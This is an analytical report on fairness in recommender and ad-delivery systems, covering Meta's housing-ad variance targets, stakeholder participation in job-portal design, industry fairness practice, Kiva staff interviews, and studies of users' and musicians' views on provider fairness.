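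Meta computes variance separately for sex and for race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race, in four categories, from surname and postal area. *Coverage* is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance falls within an agreed tolerance, either 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, from the joint letter that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed with the court, and the results for two later periods. Slightly lower targets applied to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

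| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

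The letter lists these figures without explaining them. The Fair Housing Act doesn't treat racial discrimination as less serious than sex discrimination, so the lower targets for race probably reflect what Meta's system could achieve.

The tolerance also allows large relative shortfalls for small groups, because it is measured in percentage points of all impressions. If Black users account for 12% of eligible impressions but receive 2% of an advertisement's actual impressions, and the rest of their share goes to white users, the variance is exactly 10%. The advertisement passes the looser test even though Black users receive a sixth of their baseline share.

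### Who checked, and what they could see

The consulting firm Guidehouse verified compliance. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the third of its reports, found that Meta had met every target for the last four months of 2023, with margins of 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points on race. The fifth report found wider margins on race for the summer of 2024.

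Guidehouse calculated coverage by applying Meta's formula to totals that Meta had supplied, so it is unsurprising that its figures matched Meta's exactly. It had no records of individual users or impressions, so it invented a dataset of a million users and 1,000 advertisements to test Meta's calculations. The exercise led Meta to discover that some of its samples of the eligible audience were too small, which Guidehouse calculated could have inflated coverage by at most 0.13 points. The tests also showed that coverage depends on the minimum probability the software requires before it assigns someone to a racial group. Guidehouse judged Meta's cut-off of 50% reasonable.

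### What the number missed

The VRS brings an advertisement within tolerance by changing its bids. Meta auctions each advertising slot and scores each advertisement at roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on the advertisement, plus a quality score. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the VRS measures the audience so far and then raises or lowers the bid for the next viewer. The module that makes this decision receives a numerical summary of the viewer but not the viewer's race or sex.

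The settlement counts impressions rather than people. In an example from Upturn's *VRS Explainer* (2025), 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, so its variance from an equal baseline is zero. Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by using about 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in for housing ones. The race target would allow Meta to leave out the largest 19%, which accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this.

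They also tested the system by buying 36 pairs of advertisements. Each pair ran the same advertisement twice, once with a housing label that switched on the VRS and once without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5% with the VRS. However, the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS advertisements, so they partly assumed that the system works.

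Imana and colleagues also found, independently of that estimate, that ads delivered with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget. A group can therefore make up a larger share of an ad's audience without more of its members seeing the ad, and the settlement's metric doesn't prevent this. They report that splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at lower cost. The loss of reach seems to come from Meta's design, and a target for the number of people reached might have exposed it earlier.

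### After June 2026

The agreement ran until June 27, 2026, and the injunction, the court's oversight and the government's promise not to bring related cases ended with it. The government permanently gave up its claims about the period before the settlement, but it can now sue over later conduct. Meta is still subject to the Fair Housing Act but no longer has to meet the coverage targets.

The agreement called for a report every four months. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports. The latest is from October 2024, so the page doesn't show whether Meta met the targets after August 2024. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in September 2026 that Meta still had a help page for its special category of housing, employment and financial advertisements. That suggests advertisers still have to label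 these advertisements, but it is unclear whether the VRS still runs.

### How far the example carries over to recommendation

Ad delivery resembles recommendation because in both, software predicts what each person will do and ranks accordingly. But an advertiser pays for each showing, so a correction that raises prices uses up the budget sooner. In an ordinary recommender, raising one item pushes others down and may make the results less relevant to users.

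The advertiser has also already specified who is eligible. No one does this for a song, and for a job, people often disagree about who should count as eligible. A site that compares the people who see a nursing vacancy with all its users ignores qualifications, while one that compares them with qualified nurses accepts any past inequality in access to training.

The settlement is consistent with the view that legal fairness depends on context. Meta and the government could use one formula because they had already fixed the type of advertisement, the country and the eligible audience. Even then, the formula covers only two of the seven characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. It defines compliance with the agreement, but the court did not find that a variance below 10% is lawful.

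Legal duties without numerical targets also have weaknesses. An earlier settlement, in 2019, restricted the targeting options for housing advertisements, but Imana and colleagues cite an audit that still found demographic bias in Meta's audience tools. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend the VRS to employment and credit, where the later settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with a hair-product advertisement. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. When they labelled it as housing, the figure fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated baseline, but when they labelled it as employment or credit, it was still 55–60%. The test used a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but the VRS made much less difference where no agreed target applied.

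## Deciding who takes part and who has the last word

Meta and the US government negotiated the targets for Meta's housing advertisements, and each could reject the other's proposals. People looking for homes were not parties to the negotiation. Outside a lawsuit, a platform often has no one to negotiate with, so it decides whom to ask about fairness, what to ask them, and whether their answers will change anything.

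### Six parties to one list of candidates

Burke and colleagues suggest starting with a map of everyone the recommendations affect. In one of their worked examples, job seekers upload their CVs to a job portal, the system suggests candidates for each vacancy, and an agency recruiter decides whom to contact. The portal closely resembles Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people, and Toine Bogers co-wrote both papers. The recruiter is the consumer because they receive the recommendations, even though the employer pays for the service. Burke and colleagues call the employer a *downstream* stakeholder, because the recruiter's choices affect it. Colleges and training companies are *upstream* stakeholders, because the system affects them through the people they train.

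| Party | Role | What it wants | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | Providers | Better work, pay and wellbeing | Rise in salary, working hours |
| Recruiters | Consumers | Recognition and room for their own judgement | Time per candidate, number of candidates contacted |
| Employers | Downstream | Profit and contented staff | Time until the job is filled |
| Job portal | Platform | Revenue and loyal customers | Response rate, share of candidates hired |
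| Government | Third party | Employment, social cohesion, lawful hiring | Unemployment rate, GDP growth |
| Training providers | Upstream | Income, and knowledge of which skills lead to jobs | Students' grades |

Some of these measures would be of little use to a portal. One company's ranking will hardly affect a country's GDP, so the government's interest in fair hiring should be measured more directly. Burke and colleagues propose comparing how likely recruiters are to contact qualified men with how likely they are to contact other qualified candidates.

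The parties' interests conflict most sharply over whom the recruiter should call. Jobindex staff who deal with customers told Kaya and Bogers that some employers didn't want recent graduates or people close to retirement. Some didn't want women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. Refusing such a request protects job seekers and may keep the agency within the law, but it may also annoy the paying customer.

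Time is another source of conflict. Job seekers want somebody to read their CVs, while the portal and the employer want the vacancy filled quickly. One recruiter admitted losing concentration around the twentieth CV, and an HR manager pointed out that equally qualified people on the second page never get the offer. Employers also compete for recruiters' effort. A sales manager suspected that recruiters, without realising it, worked harder for a famous company than for a small one that might buy the service only a few times.

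Even stakeholders listed in the same row of the table can disagree. One job seeker wanted each vacancy shown to as many people as possible, while others didn't want to hear about jobs they had no chance of getting.

A map of interests leaves out how much each party stands to lose and how much power it has. Kaya and Bogers stress that the harms differ, since discrimination can deprive a job seeker of a livelihood. *Recommending With, Not For* uses the word "stakeholder" but warns that it obscures differences in power. An employer who dislikes the service can take its business elsewhere, while a job seeker who withdraws a CV removes only one of the portal's 160,000 records.

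Some people may be missing from the map. Burke and colleagues advise asking the platform's staff first, then asking consumers and providers who else is affected. This is practical, but it can miss people none of them would think of. A travel app, for example, can send crowds to a neighbourhood whose residents have never used it. *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 publications, 24 from tourism management and 20 from computer science. Tourism researchers paid close attention to local communities and used participatory methods to learn what they needed. Computer scientists relied mostly on a few formal criteria, and one of the reviewed papers observed that most fairness research considered only two groups. In hiring, the closest equivalent to the neighbourhood's residents may be job seekers with no CV in the database, whom the system can't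 recommend however fairly it ranks everyone else.

### Who can speak for a group

Since a platform can't interview a whole group, it can invite everyone to respond, work with a few representatives, or ask its own employees what outsiders want. Kaya and Bogers used a mixture of these methods, so their study shows the drawbacks of each.

They sent a short survey to a panel of job seekers who had agreed to hear from the agency, and 246 replied. Of these, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and the reason they most often suspected was their age. A survey like this is cheap and reaches many people, but it collects brief answers to questions someone else wrote. It also misses people who never joined the panel, so the share reporting unfair treatment, 30%, may be different among Danish job seekers as a whole.

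Interviews give more detail but reach far fewer people. Kaya and Bogers interviewed nine job seekers for 30 to 45 minutes each. Seven were men, although gender was the second most common suspected cause of unfair treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that the group could have been more diverse. They had considered group discussions but found it impossible to gather people at one time and place. Employers were even harder to recruit because most had no time or no interest. The researchers ended up with five after asking sales staff which companies might want to talk about fairness, so employers who avoid hiring mothers, for example, were unlikely to be included.

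Burke and colleagues suggest that a sample is large enough when further interviews reveal no new values, goals or ways of using the system. That is a reasonable rule for finding out which concerns exist, but it doesn't show how many people share each one or give the interviewees authority to accept a compromise for others.

Elected representatives would have more of that authority. Participatory design, in which people help design the technology they will use, began in Scandinavia. Its early projects helped trade unions influence the technology their members worked with, according to *Recommending With, Not For*. Union officials answer to members, who can replace them. But an election needs a list of voters and an organisation to run it. Recruiters at one agency could easily manage this, but it would be harder for job seekers, who don't know one another and hope to leave the group within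 months. Burke and colleagues leave the shared governance of recommender systems to future research.

A platform's own employees are the easiest representatives to find. At Jobindex, 26 of the 40 interviewees were staff. Ten were recruiters, who spoke for themselves as consumers, and the other 16 worked in departments such as sales and HR. The 2023 study of fairness at Kiva relied entirely on 23 employees, and Kaya and Bogers note that lenders, borrowers and lending partners did not take part directly.

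Employees see many cases and can report things that outsiders would rather hide. Agency staff described employers' reluctance to hire mothers, while employers described a milder fault, a tendency to choose people who resembled the existing team. However, employees tend to see the service from the perspective of their own jobs. When Kaya and Bogers asked what fairness meant, only one of the 26 staff mentioned both the candidates and the companies that pay.

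Some researchers have tried an even cheaper substitute, using a generative AI model to answer in place of participants. *Recommending With, Not For* argues that this conflicts with the values of representing, including and understanding people. A model might suggest useful questions for an interviewer, but job seekers have not authorised it to agree to anything on their behalf.

### Designing with people, and the charge of token participation

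*Recommending With, Not For* argues that the people a recommender affects should help design it, as well as take part in studies of it. In the usual process, designers think of a change, try it on stored data and then test it on users. Users can only react to options the designers have already chosen. The system therefore reflects the designers' values and their impression of what everyone else values.

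The paper sets out a scale of how much influence people have over a design. At the lowest level, *consultation*, designers ask people for their opinions. *Involvement* gives people more of a chance to contribute to decisions. In *participation*, they guide the process and can even set its agenda, and in *co-production*, they have an equal say over goals and outcomes. People who fully co-produced a recommender would have as much authority as its designers to decide whether it was good enough to launch.

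The paper also distinguishes "power to" from "power over". Suppose a portal lets job seekers hide their CVs from certain employers. This gives job seekers power to act within the system, but no power over how it ranks them or over the process that produced the ranking.

Many projects stay near the bottom of the scale. Critics cited in the paper object to AI projects that hold a single workshop to collect reactions to something the designers have already made. Some call this "participation-washing". A company can announce that it consulted job seekers and so make it look as if they approved a decision it had already made. This may be worse than no consultation, because it takes up people's time and makes their later complaints easier to dismiss.

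One reply is to give participants real power. *Recommending With, Not For* proposes involving them before anyone has decided that a recommender is needed, letting them suggest who else should join, and sharing decisions about data, objectives and evaluation with them. It also hypothesizes that people will trust a system more if they or their communities had a meaningful say in creating it.

Consultation can also be honest and useful if the company hasn't yet made up its mind. One way to check is to ask which answers would have changed the decision. Jobindex was already using its recommender, so the interviews were unlikely to lead to its removal. The choice of fairness metrics was more open, and Kaya and Bogers plan to use what they learned to design an auditing framework for the agency, so the interviewees could influence what the agency measures. But the researchers translated the answers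 into metrics, and nothing obliges the agency to act on the results. Kaya and Bogers describe part of their method as co-design, but on this scale it is consultation or, at most, involvement.

A platform should take more care over selecting participants when it gives them more authority. If nine job seekers only advise the agency, a skewed sample gives it incomplete information, but if they can veto a ranking that affects 160,000 people, the others may reasonably ask who chose them. The company's designers have no mandate from job seekers either, so this difficulty is not a reason to leave the decision to them.

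Participants also need to understand what they are deciding. Nobody can tell whether a system gives providers equal opportunity by looking at one list of recommendations, or even at many lists shown to one user. *Recommending With, Not For* acknowledges that even experienced designers can find the metrics hard to interpret. Participatory projects are hardest to run on the platforms that affect the most people, because a manageable group can't easily represent the users and sellers of a global service. The paper therefore expects these projects to begin with small systems, such as one that helps an artists' collective match clients with its members' work.

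### Who decides at seven large companies

Large technology companies are currently far from sharing power. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* draws on interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year. The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, three years before publication, so some of the companies may have reorganised since.

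Fairness work at these companies goes through three phases. In the prototyping phase, engineers request data, and the legal team tells them which features, such as sensitive attributes, they may not use. The engineers also guess where the data might be unfair and write metrics to test those guesses. In the internal phase, they check the metrics before launch and look by hand for unexpected results. However, stored data can't show how people will react to new recommendations. The collaborative phase begins when the model goes live for testing, and the company's fairness team typically gives its advice only then.

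The legal team had much more authority than the fairness team. One engineer said that a refusal from the legal team was "a clear 'no'", with reasons, but most of the engineers could choose whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One said that their team would normally remove a single feature on request, but that a change requiring a lot of work would probably need a broader discussion. The advice is therefore most likely to take effect where following it takes the least work, which may not be where the unfairness is greatest. Removing a feature is also a weak remedy, because a model that isn't given a person's sex can still respond to job titles or hobbies that differ between women and men.

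Where the law did not specify what to measure, engineers largely decided for themselves. They usually started with metrics from their own earlier projects, which one engineer called "intuition-based", and seldom drew on research. By the end of a typical project, they had written more than five new metrics. Each new metric also contains a judgement about who is owed what, although an experienced engineer's hunch about where a system fails is valuable and some problems appear only after launch. Users influenced later versions through their feedback and behaviour. In the terms of *Recommending With, Not For*, this made them evaluators of the engineers' idea of fairness.

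The 11 engineers who made these judgements each spent 10% or less of their working hours on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. One recalled that the harm done by a previous employer's platform had not seemed bad enough to justify spending half the team's time on it. Most were neutral about getting more time for fairness because their managers rewarded progress on other metrics.

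The engineers also had trouble understanding the fairness team, because some of its members came from psychology or communication and used unfamiliar terms. The fairness team joined late, so it had to ask what the engineers' abbreviations meant and sometimes commented on outdated designs. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes the "invisible labor" of employees who bridge such gaps. Having a dedicated fairness team may not remove the need for this work, since all 11 engineers had one and the gaps remained.

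One engineer wished for fairness guidelines as clear as the legal team's. The fairness team could easily join projects at the start, as the legal team does, but clear rules are harder to supply, and *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* acknowledges that rigid ones may not work in practice. A company can still give its engineers a goal for one system without having a rule for every system, as long as somebody has the authority to choose that goal and the time to find out whom it would affect.

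All 11 people interviewed for the study were engineers willing to discuss fairness. Legal and fairness staff might describe the same meetings differently, and engineers who declined an interview may care less about fairness than those who accepted.

### Pragmatic fairness

Fairness specialists also lack time and authority. For the doctoral dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) interviewed 21 experts on machine learning fairness or recommender systems, 10 from universities and 11 from industry. Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) presented the findings in a conference paper, *Pragmatic Fairness*. The dissertation divides a fairness evaluation into three stages: scoping (which includes deciding whose fairness to examine), measuring, and interpreting the results. The experts described constraints at every stage.

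Some constraints came from competing interests within the company. One expert recalled product teams that said they were interested in a fairness evaluation but asked the evaluators to come back in three to six months. Another noted that recommending less popular providers might conflict with the need to earn revenue.

Evaluators also lacked power and access. Senior staff might hand them a definition of fairness, or a product manager might decide what counted as success. Several had no demographic data to compare groups. One said that asking users about unreleased features was too great a publicity risk, even if the users signed confidentiality agreements. Another saw no way to test a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before launch.

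Evaluators needed support from executives, who were more likely to back a metric that they could understand and that didn't hurt the business. Smith cites an earlier study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), for the finding that incentives for fairness work best when they come from leadership. That study drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 10 large companies and a survey of 267 more.

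Under such pressure the experts tended to *satisfice*, Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory result when the best one is out of reach. Smith defines *pragmatic fairness* as the path from business constraints to an evaluation that is good enough. One expert accepted that a simple metric might make an evaluation worse, but saw it as a start that a team could refine later. Another, who had no demographic data, looked for more creative ways to analyse the system.

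Smith defends this approach by drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can make a society more just without first describing a perfectly just one. Similarly, the marketplace could start raising new sellers' exposure before people agreed on the target.

The strength of this defence depends on which obstacles count as constraints. Data protection law may stop a company from collecting people's ethnicity, but the company sets its own research budgets and deadlines. Nobody can test a model on thousands of people in every country in two weeks, for example, but the company could allow more time. To an evaluator without authority, legal and self-imposed limits probably feel much the same. If the company treats its own limits as fixed, its commercial priorities determine how much fairness is "satisfactory", and the providers who lose exposure may never learn that it had a choice.

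Commercial priorities can also determine the goal itself. One expert said that companies currently set fairness goals by asking what gives customers the best experience, so that the company makes the most money. A company that reasons this way can neglect small providers and still meet its goal, because the goal never included helping them at the expense of revenue.

Philosophical criticism of ideal theories doesn't justify using revenue to set the fairness goal. Smith cites Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* for the argument that many fairness metrics assume a perfectly just world. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, reports a wider complaint that such methods are unsuitable where there is structural injustice and where action is limited by what is feasible. These are reasons to consider real circumstances when choosing what to do. Revenue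 targets are among those circumstances, but unlike a history of discrimination, they don't give anyone a claim to fairer treatment.

Pragmatic fairness is easier to defend when a team writes down its goal before it looks at the budget, and then reports how far the evaluation falls short of that goal. A job portal might aim to give qualified candidates of every ethnic background an equal chance, find that it has no data on ethnicity, and test only for age and sex this year. If it reports this gap, job seekers and regulators can see what is missing and press for it, which they couldn't do if the portal described the age and sex test as its fairness goal. Smith similarly recommends that practitioners openly acknowledge whom a fairness measure will benefit and whom it will disadvantage.

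Somebody also has to decide whether the shortfall is acceptable. Drawing on 15 interviews at Spotify, Smith describes a division of labour in which fairness experts define the goals, qualitative researchers check the team's assumptions against the experience of those affected, and product managers make the final decision and accept responsibility for it. The advantage is that everyone knows who is responsible. But companies tend to reward such work by business results, so the person who judges whether the system is fair enough may also lose out if it is made fairer. One of the 21 experts saw a benefit in keeping evaluators separate from the teams that build the models, because those teams are under pressure to ship quickly. Separation achieves little, though, unless the evaluators can delay a launch. The engineers in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* worked with separate fairness teams, and most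 of the engineers could reject those teams' advice.

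## Finding out what people mean by fairness

Once a company has decided whose views on fairness matter, it has to learn what those views are. Researchers often use semi-structured interviews, in which they work from a list of topics and follow up on each person's answers. Such interviews suit the early stages, when a company doesn't yet know what to ask in a survey.

### How the questions shape the answers

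The researcher first has to decide whether to define fairness for participants. Smith left it undefined in focus groups with content creators and dating-app users, and asked them to recall times when a platform had treated them fairly or unfairly by their own standards. The participants later designed their own metrics. Leaving fairness undefined keeps the researcher's theory out of the answers, but people rarely mention kinds of unfairness they have never thought about.

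For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at a US university about how recommender systems work and what fairness means in that context. Very few had ever considered whether recommendations could be unfair to providers, but after a short discussion, many said that fairness to providers was important to them.

The interviewers presented provider fairness as showing more of the items that a system consistently leaves out. The students approved of that version, but might have been less keen on exposure in proportion to merit. Sonboli and colleagues also warn that people tend to agree with an interviewer face to face, and may want to sound generous when the subject is a charity. These pressures may have raised the students' support for provider fairness, but they don't explain why so few students had thought about providers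 beforehand, so that earlier finding is more reliable.

After the interviews, researchers *code* the transcripts, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. In open coding, the labels come from the transcripts. In deductive coding, researchers start with a list of categories and look for passages that fit. Open coding is more likely to pick up an unfamiliar idea, while a fixed list makes it easier to compare studies. With either method, the themes depend partly on the researcher's judgment, and Smith accepts that someone else might draw different themes from the same transcripts.

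### Four ideas of fairness at Kiva

The 2023 study of Kiva used both kinds of coding. Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 employees from nine teams, who worked in five countries on three continents. Kiva's head of data science, a co-author of the paper, suggested the first interviewees, who then suggested others. The interviewers asked employees about their jobs, how they applied fairness in their work, what made that difficult and how they used Kiva's technology. Questions like these lead people to describe their decisions as well as what they think fairness means.

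The researchers began with open coding, then tried to sort the results by stakeholder. That failed because ideas of fairness did not match stakeholders one to one. They finally used four classes of ethical theory from research on fairness in machine learning, and called each a *fairness logic*, a principle that guides how people put fairness into practice. The table uses invented loans to show how the four logics apply to choosing which loan to put at the top of a lender's page.

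| Logic | What makes the choice fair | Loan in the top place |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | It does the most good or the least harm | An irrigation pump in a very poor country, or a shop loan that the borrower will almost certainly repay |
| Contract | Everyone has an equal opportunity | A loan from a region whose listings often miss their targets |
| Character | Money goes to those who deserve it | The borrower this lender finds most worthy |
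| Duty | Kiva meets its obligations | A safe loan if the main duty is to protect lenders' money, or an overlooked borrower's if it is to avoid adding to discrimination |

Kiva uses a scorecard to rate how much good a loan is likely to do, based on factors including the type of loan, poverty in the country and the lending partner's past impact. One employee found it hard to rank loans this way because everybody who applies needs some help. Others described lenders who prefer poor countries to the United States because they want their money to go further. A colleague objected that many Americans lack equal opportunity too.

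Employees who reasoned from equal opportunity looked for unmet needs. One focused on countries that lacked investment from any source, and another mentioned translation for borrowers who don't speak English and technical help for elderly borrowers.

Employees used the character logic almost entirely when talking about lenders. Some lenders are comfortable judging who deserves a loan. Others dislike choosing between two people in need, and Kiva lets them hand over that choice through automatic lending. Many lenders rely on the borrower's photograph. One employee worried about borrowers who hadn't felt like smiling that day, or who came from cultures where people smile less in pictures.

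Smith and colleagues describe duty as a "meta" logic because a rule can serve any of the other three logics. Its most useful contribution is an argument about Kiva's responsibility for which loans get funded. One employee recalled colleagues who saw Kiva as a marketplace that isn't to blame when some loans go unfunded. The employee rejected this view because Kiva's staff wrote the rules for listing loans and built the algorithm that presents them.

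The four logics work well as a checklist of what colleagues may mean by "fair". They are weaker evidence that people at Kiva have exactly four ideas of fairness, because the researchers took the logics from the literature. Hervé Moulin's four concepts would divide the same transcripts differently. Filling gaps in investment, for example, would count as compensation. The researchers acknowledge that their logics have a Western bias and mention Ubuntu, a group of African traditions that emphasise community and context, as an alternative that no interviewee expressed.

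### Where the ideas conflict

The researchers identified three tensions from passages that did not fit any single logic. The first is between impact and repayment risk. Kiva's internal research suggested that many high-impact loans may also be high-risk, since helping someone out of financial insecurity can mean lending to someone who may be unable to repay. Favouring these loans helps borrowers at lenders' expense, while favouring safe loans neglects some of the people Kiva exists to serve.

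One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. Kiva's repayment rates, 97.1% through partners and 72.8% for direct US loans, give a rough idea of how much this matters. If borrowers repay either everything or nothing, and a lender re-lends whatever comes back for five rounds in total, the $25 funds an average of 4.7 loans at the higher rate and 2.9 at the lower one. A risky loan would therefore have to do about 60% more good than a safe one to make up the difference. Some may well do that much good, so re-lending reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

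The second tension is between equal opportunity and lenders' preferences. A Kiva employee had heard lenders say they wouldn't fund a beauty salon because it didn't seem important. Loans to borrowers in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia get funded more slowly than loans to borrowers in Africa. A recommender that learns from lenders' choices will tend to repeat them. But if Kiva pushes unpopular loans too hard, lenders may leave, and there would be less money for all borrowers.

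The third tension, between equal opportunity and the need to keep money moving through the site, would exist even if lenders had no prejudices. Helping the most excluded borrowers can mean steering lenders towards riskier loans, and an employee feared that lenders who lost money on them would feel misled. Kiva would then have less money to lend and might struggle to sustain itself.

Equal opportunity is itself also ambiguous, as the case of women borrowers shows. Kiva gives priority to women because the world's financial systems underfund them. Yet three employees said women on Kiva are much more likely than men to receive funding. Fairness might require showing men's loans more if Kiva compares borrowers only on its own site, where men are at a disadvantage. But if it considers the wider economy, women's advantage on the site offsets a small part of their disadvantage elsewhere. One employee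 added that in some countries a man may be the only earner in his household, and so may need the loan more.

Kiva can measure the gender gap on its site precisely and still not know which comparison to use. A goal such as "equal opportunity for women and men" is therefore incomplete until it specifies where the opportunity has to be equal.

The study's information about lenders is second-hand. The researchers ran pilot interviews with one lender and one employee of a lending partner, but kept them for a future study. Kiva could check some of its staff's beliefs, such as those about regions and gender, against its funding records, but it would have to ask lenders whether they would feel misled.

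### What users accept for the sake of providers

*Exploring User Opinions of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Smith, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020) also reports that most of the 30 students would give up more personalisation to give more providers a chance as the risk to providers grew, though none wanted to give it up completely. Many thought fairness should be a central goal in recommendations for housing, jobs, health care and finance. One student said it mattered less for films and songs, though musicians who live on streaming income might disagree.

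The students' willingness also depended on what kind of organisation was asking. They trusted a nonprofit's fairness goals more than a company's, so support for provider fairness on Kiva may not carry over to a shopping site. A student who had sold goods on Etsy, the online craft market, sympathised with sellers and wanted more fairness for them than the other students did.

Most of the students wanted the platform to explain its fairness goals. Some wanted the explanation on a page about the company's values, and others preferred a short note beside each recommendation. When Kiva was the example, many wanted to know why borrowers in a particular region receive too little funding and what good a loan there would do.

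The participants did not want an explanation designed to change their minds. One student suggested that the platform announce the change to its algorithm and then show the whole list without highlighting any item. Another wanted fairness on by default, with an option to switch it off, because this could help people notice their own biases. Sonboli and colleagues recommend that explanations state the fairness goal, give the reason for it and leave the decision to the user.

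These recommendations are hard to combine. A paragraph about how much a loan would help an underfunded region both informs and persuades. And if users can switch fairness off, they can override a policy meant to benefit borrowers. That may be acceptable on a site that depends on voluntary lending, but it would be a poor rule for a hiring site, where recruiters could opt out of treating candidates fairly.

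The students were aged 18 to 32, and half were studying computing or a related subject. They only imagined themselves as lenders, so their answers are better evidence of what confuses newcomers than of what Kiva's lenders would tolerate.

European listeners put more emphasis on money. Holm and Sørensen, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming*, summarise interviews with 36 users of streaming services. One compared the music business to a cake and thought the largest slice should go to whoever baked it. Others suspected that record companies pay for recommendations, and several wanted platforms to label paid promotion. A fairness goal that covers only exposure would not address the first listener's complaint, because two artists with equal exposure can earn very different amounts under different contracts.

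### Where musicians disagree

Musicians have thought about provider fairness more than most listeners because their careers depend on it. For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, in Spanish between December 2019 and March 2020. They had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. Each interview began with about ten minutes explaining the project and how music recommenders work.

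Several complaints were about how the platform presents artists, which a band could object to even if it received its full share of exposure. Two artists disliked seeing decade-old songs at the top of their profiles. One of them also found that an automatic "radio" playlist based on his band included artists whose ideology he rejected.

The artists disagreed over whether those with larger catalogues should be recommended more, as they would be under a target based on catalogue share. Three thought they should, four thought they shouldn't and two were undecided. One supporter argued that listeners are bound to come across someone who has made 25 records. One opponent knew of amazing bands with only one ten-song album and said listeners would never find them under such a rule.

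They also differed over quotas for local music. Three supported them, and most of the others wanted platforms to promote local artists but doubted that quotas were the right method. One suggested giving more weight to artists who live closer to the listener, because national borders don't always match cultural ones. Another wanted large countries to reserve space for music from small ones.

Ferraro and colleagues report that all nine artists agreed that platforms should promote women until listening is balanced, and that all nine raised the issue themselves in response to an open question that did not mention gender. However, the published interview guide gives gender as an example in its question about influencing users, though the interviewer may have phrased the question differently in conversation. For one of the nine artists, the table of coded passages also contains nothing about gender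 balance. It is safer to conclude that most of these artists strongly supported gender balance, possibly after a prompt.

A Dutch study with similar questions found artists divided over whether platforms should select music by gender. For *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) spoke to 17 artists in 14 interviews in early 2022, after a 12-minute introduction to music recommenders. In seven interviews, artists wanted platforms to promote music by women and non-binary people. In five they opposed selecting music by gender, and in two they were undecided.

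Supporters argued that girls who mostly see male musicians may not imagine becoming musicians themselves. Opponents thought an artist's gender should not affect recommendations, and some feared that listeners would be less satisfied. One metal musician added that software cannot reliably tell a singer's gender from the voice. Five of the nine men were opposed, compared with one of the eight women and non-binary artists.

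Gender balance cannot explain the difference between the two studies, since the Spanish-speaking group was also mostly male. The studies also differed in country, date and wording. The Dutch guide asked directly whether and how recommenders should promote artists from under-represented groups, which invites people to argue about methods. Platform staff who had read only one of the studies could easily have misjudged how far artists agree.

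The Dutch artists were just as divided over location. Those in six interviews wanted more local recommendations, those in four preferred a global approach, and the rest were undecided. The artists also considered listeners as well as their own exposure. In ten interviews, they suggested that recommenders should allow for different types of listener, and some thought a platform should cut back on unfamiliar music if users didn't like it.

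Dinnissen and Bauer started from the earlier study's questions and codes, then added new codes as needed. This makes the disagreements easier to compare, but it also made similar topics likely to come up in both studies. The number of passages on a topic is a poor measure of how much artists care about it, since that number also depends on the questions asked. In the first study, new music had more than twice as many coded passages as income, but the interview guide had two main questions about new artists and new music and only one about income.

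### Users and engineers on a Chinese platform

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared the people who build a recommender with the people who use it. They interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of a large Chinese platform that sells local services such as restaurant meals. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The researchers drew up a list of values from earlier studies, revised it in two focus groups, and then asked each interviewee which values mattered and what those values meant.

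Both sides valued fairness, but they had different problems in mind. Practitioners thought the platform needed it to survive. They worried that a few popular shops would get most of the recommendations and that the other shops would leave. They also wanted users to receive information of equal quality.

Users were more concerned about prices. Many suspected that the platform charged regular customers more, and one believed that iPhone owners sometimes paid extra. They also disliked the idea that shops could buy a better position. Giving small shops much more exposure would not necessarily address the complaint about prices.

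Engineers' efforts to be fair could even make users more suspicious. One user said that new shops in the recommendations always seemed to have paid a lot of money to be there. Engineers may have ranked those shops higher to give them a fair chance, but users who see only the result can't tell whether a shop paid for its place.

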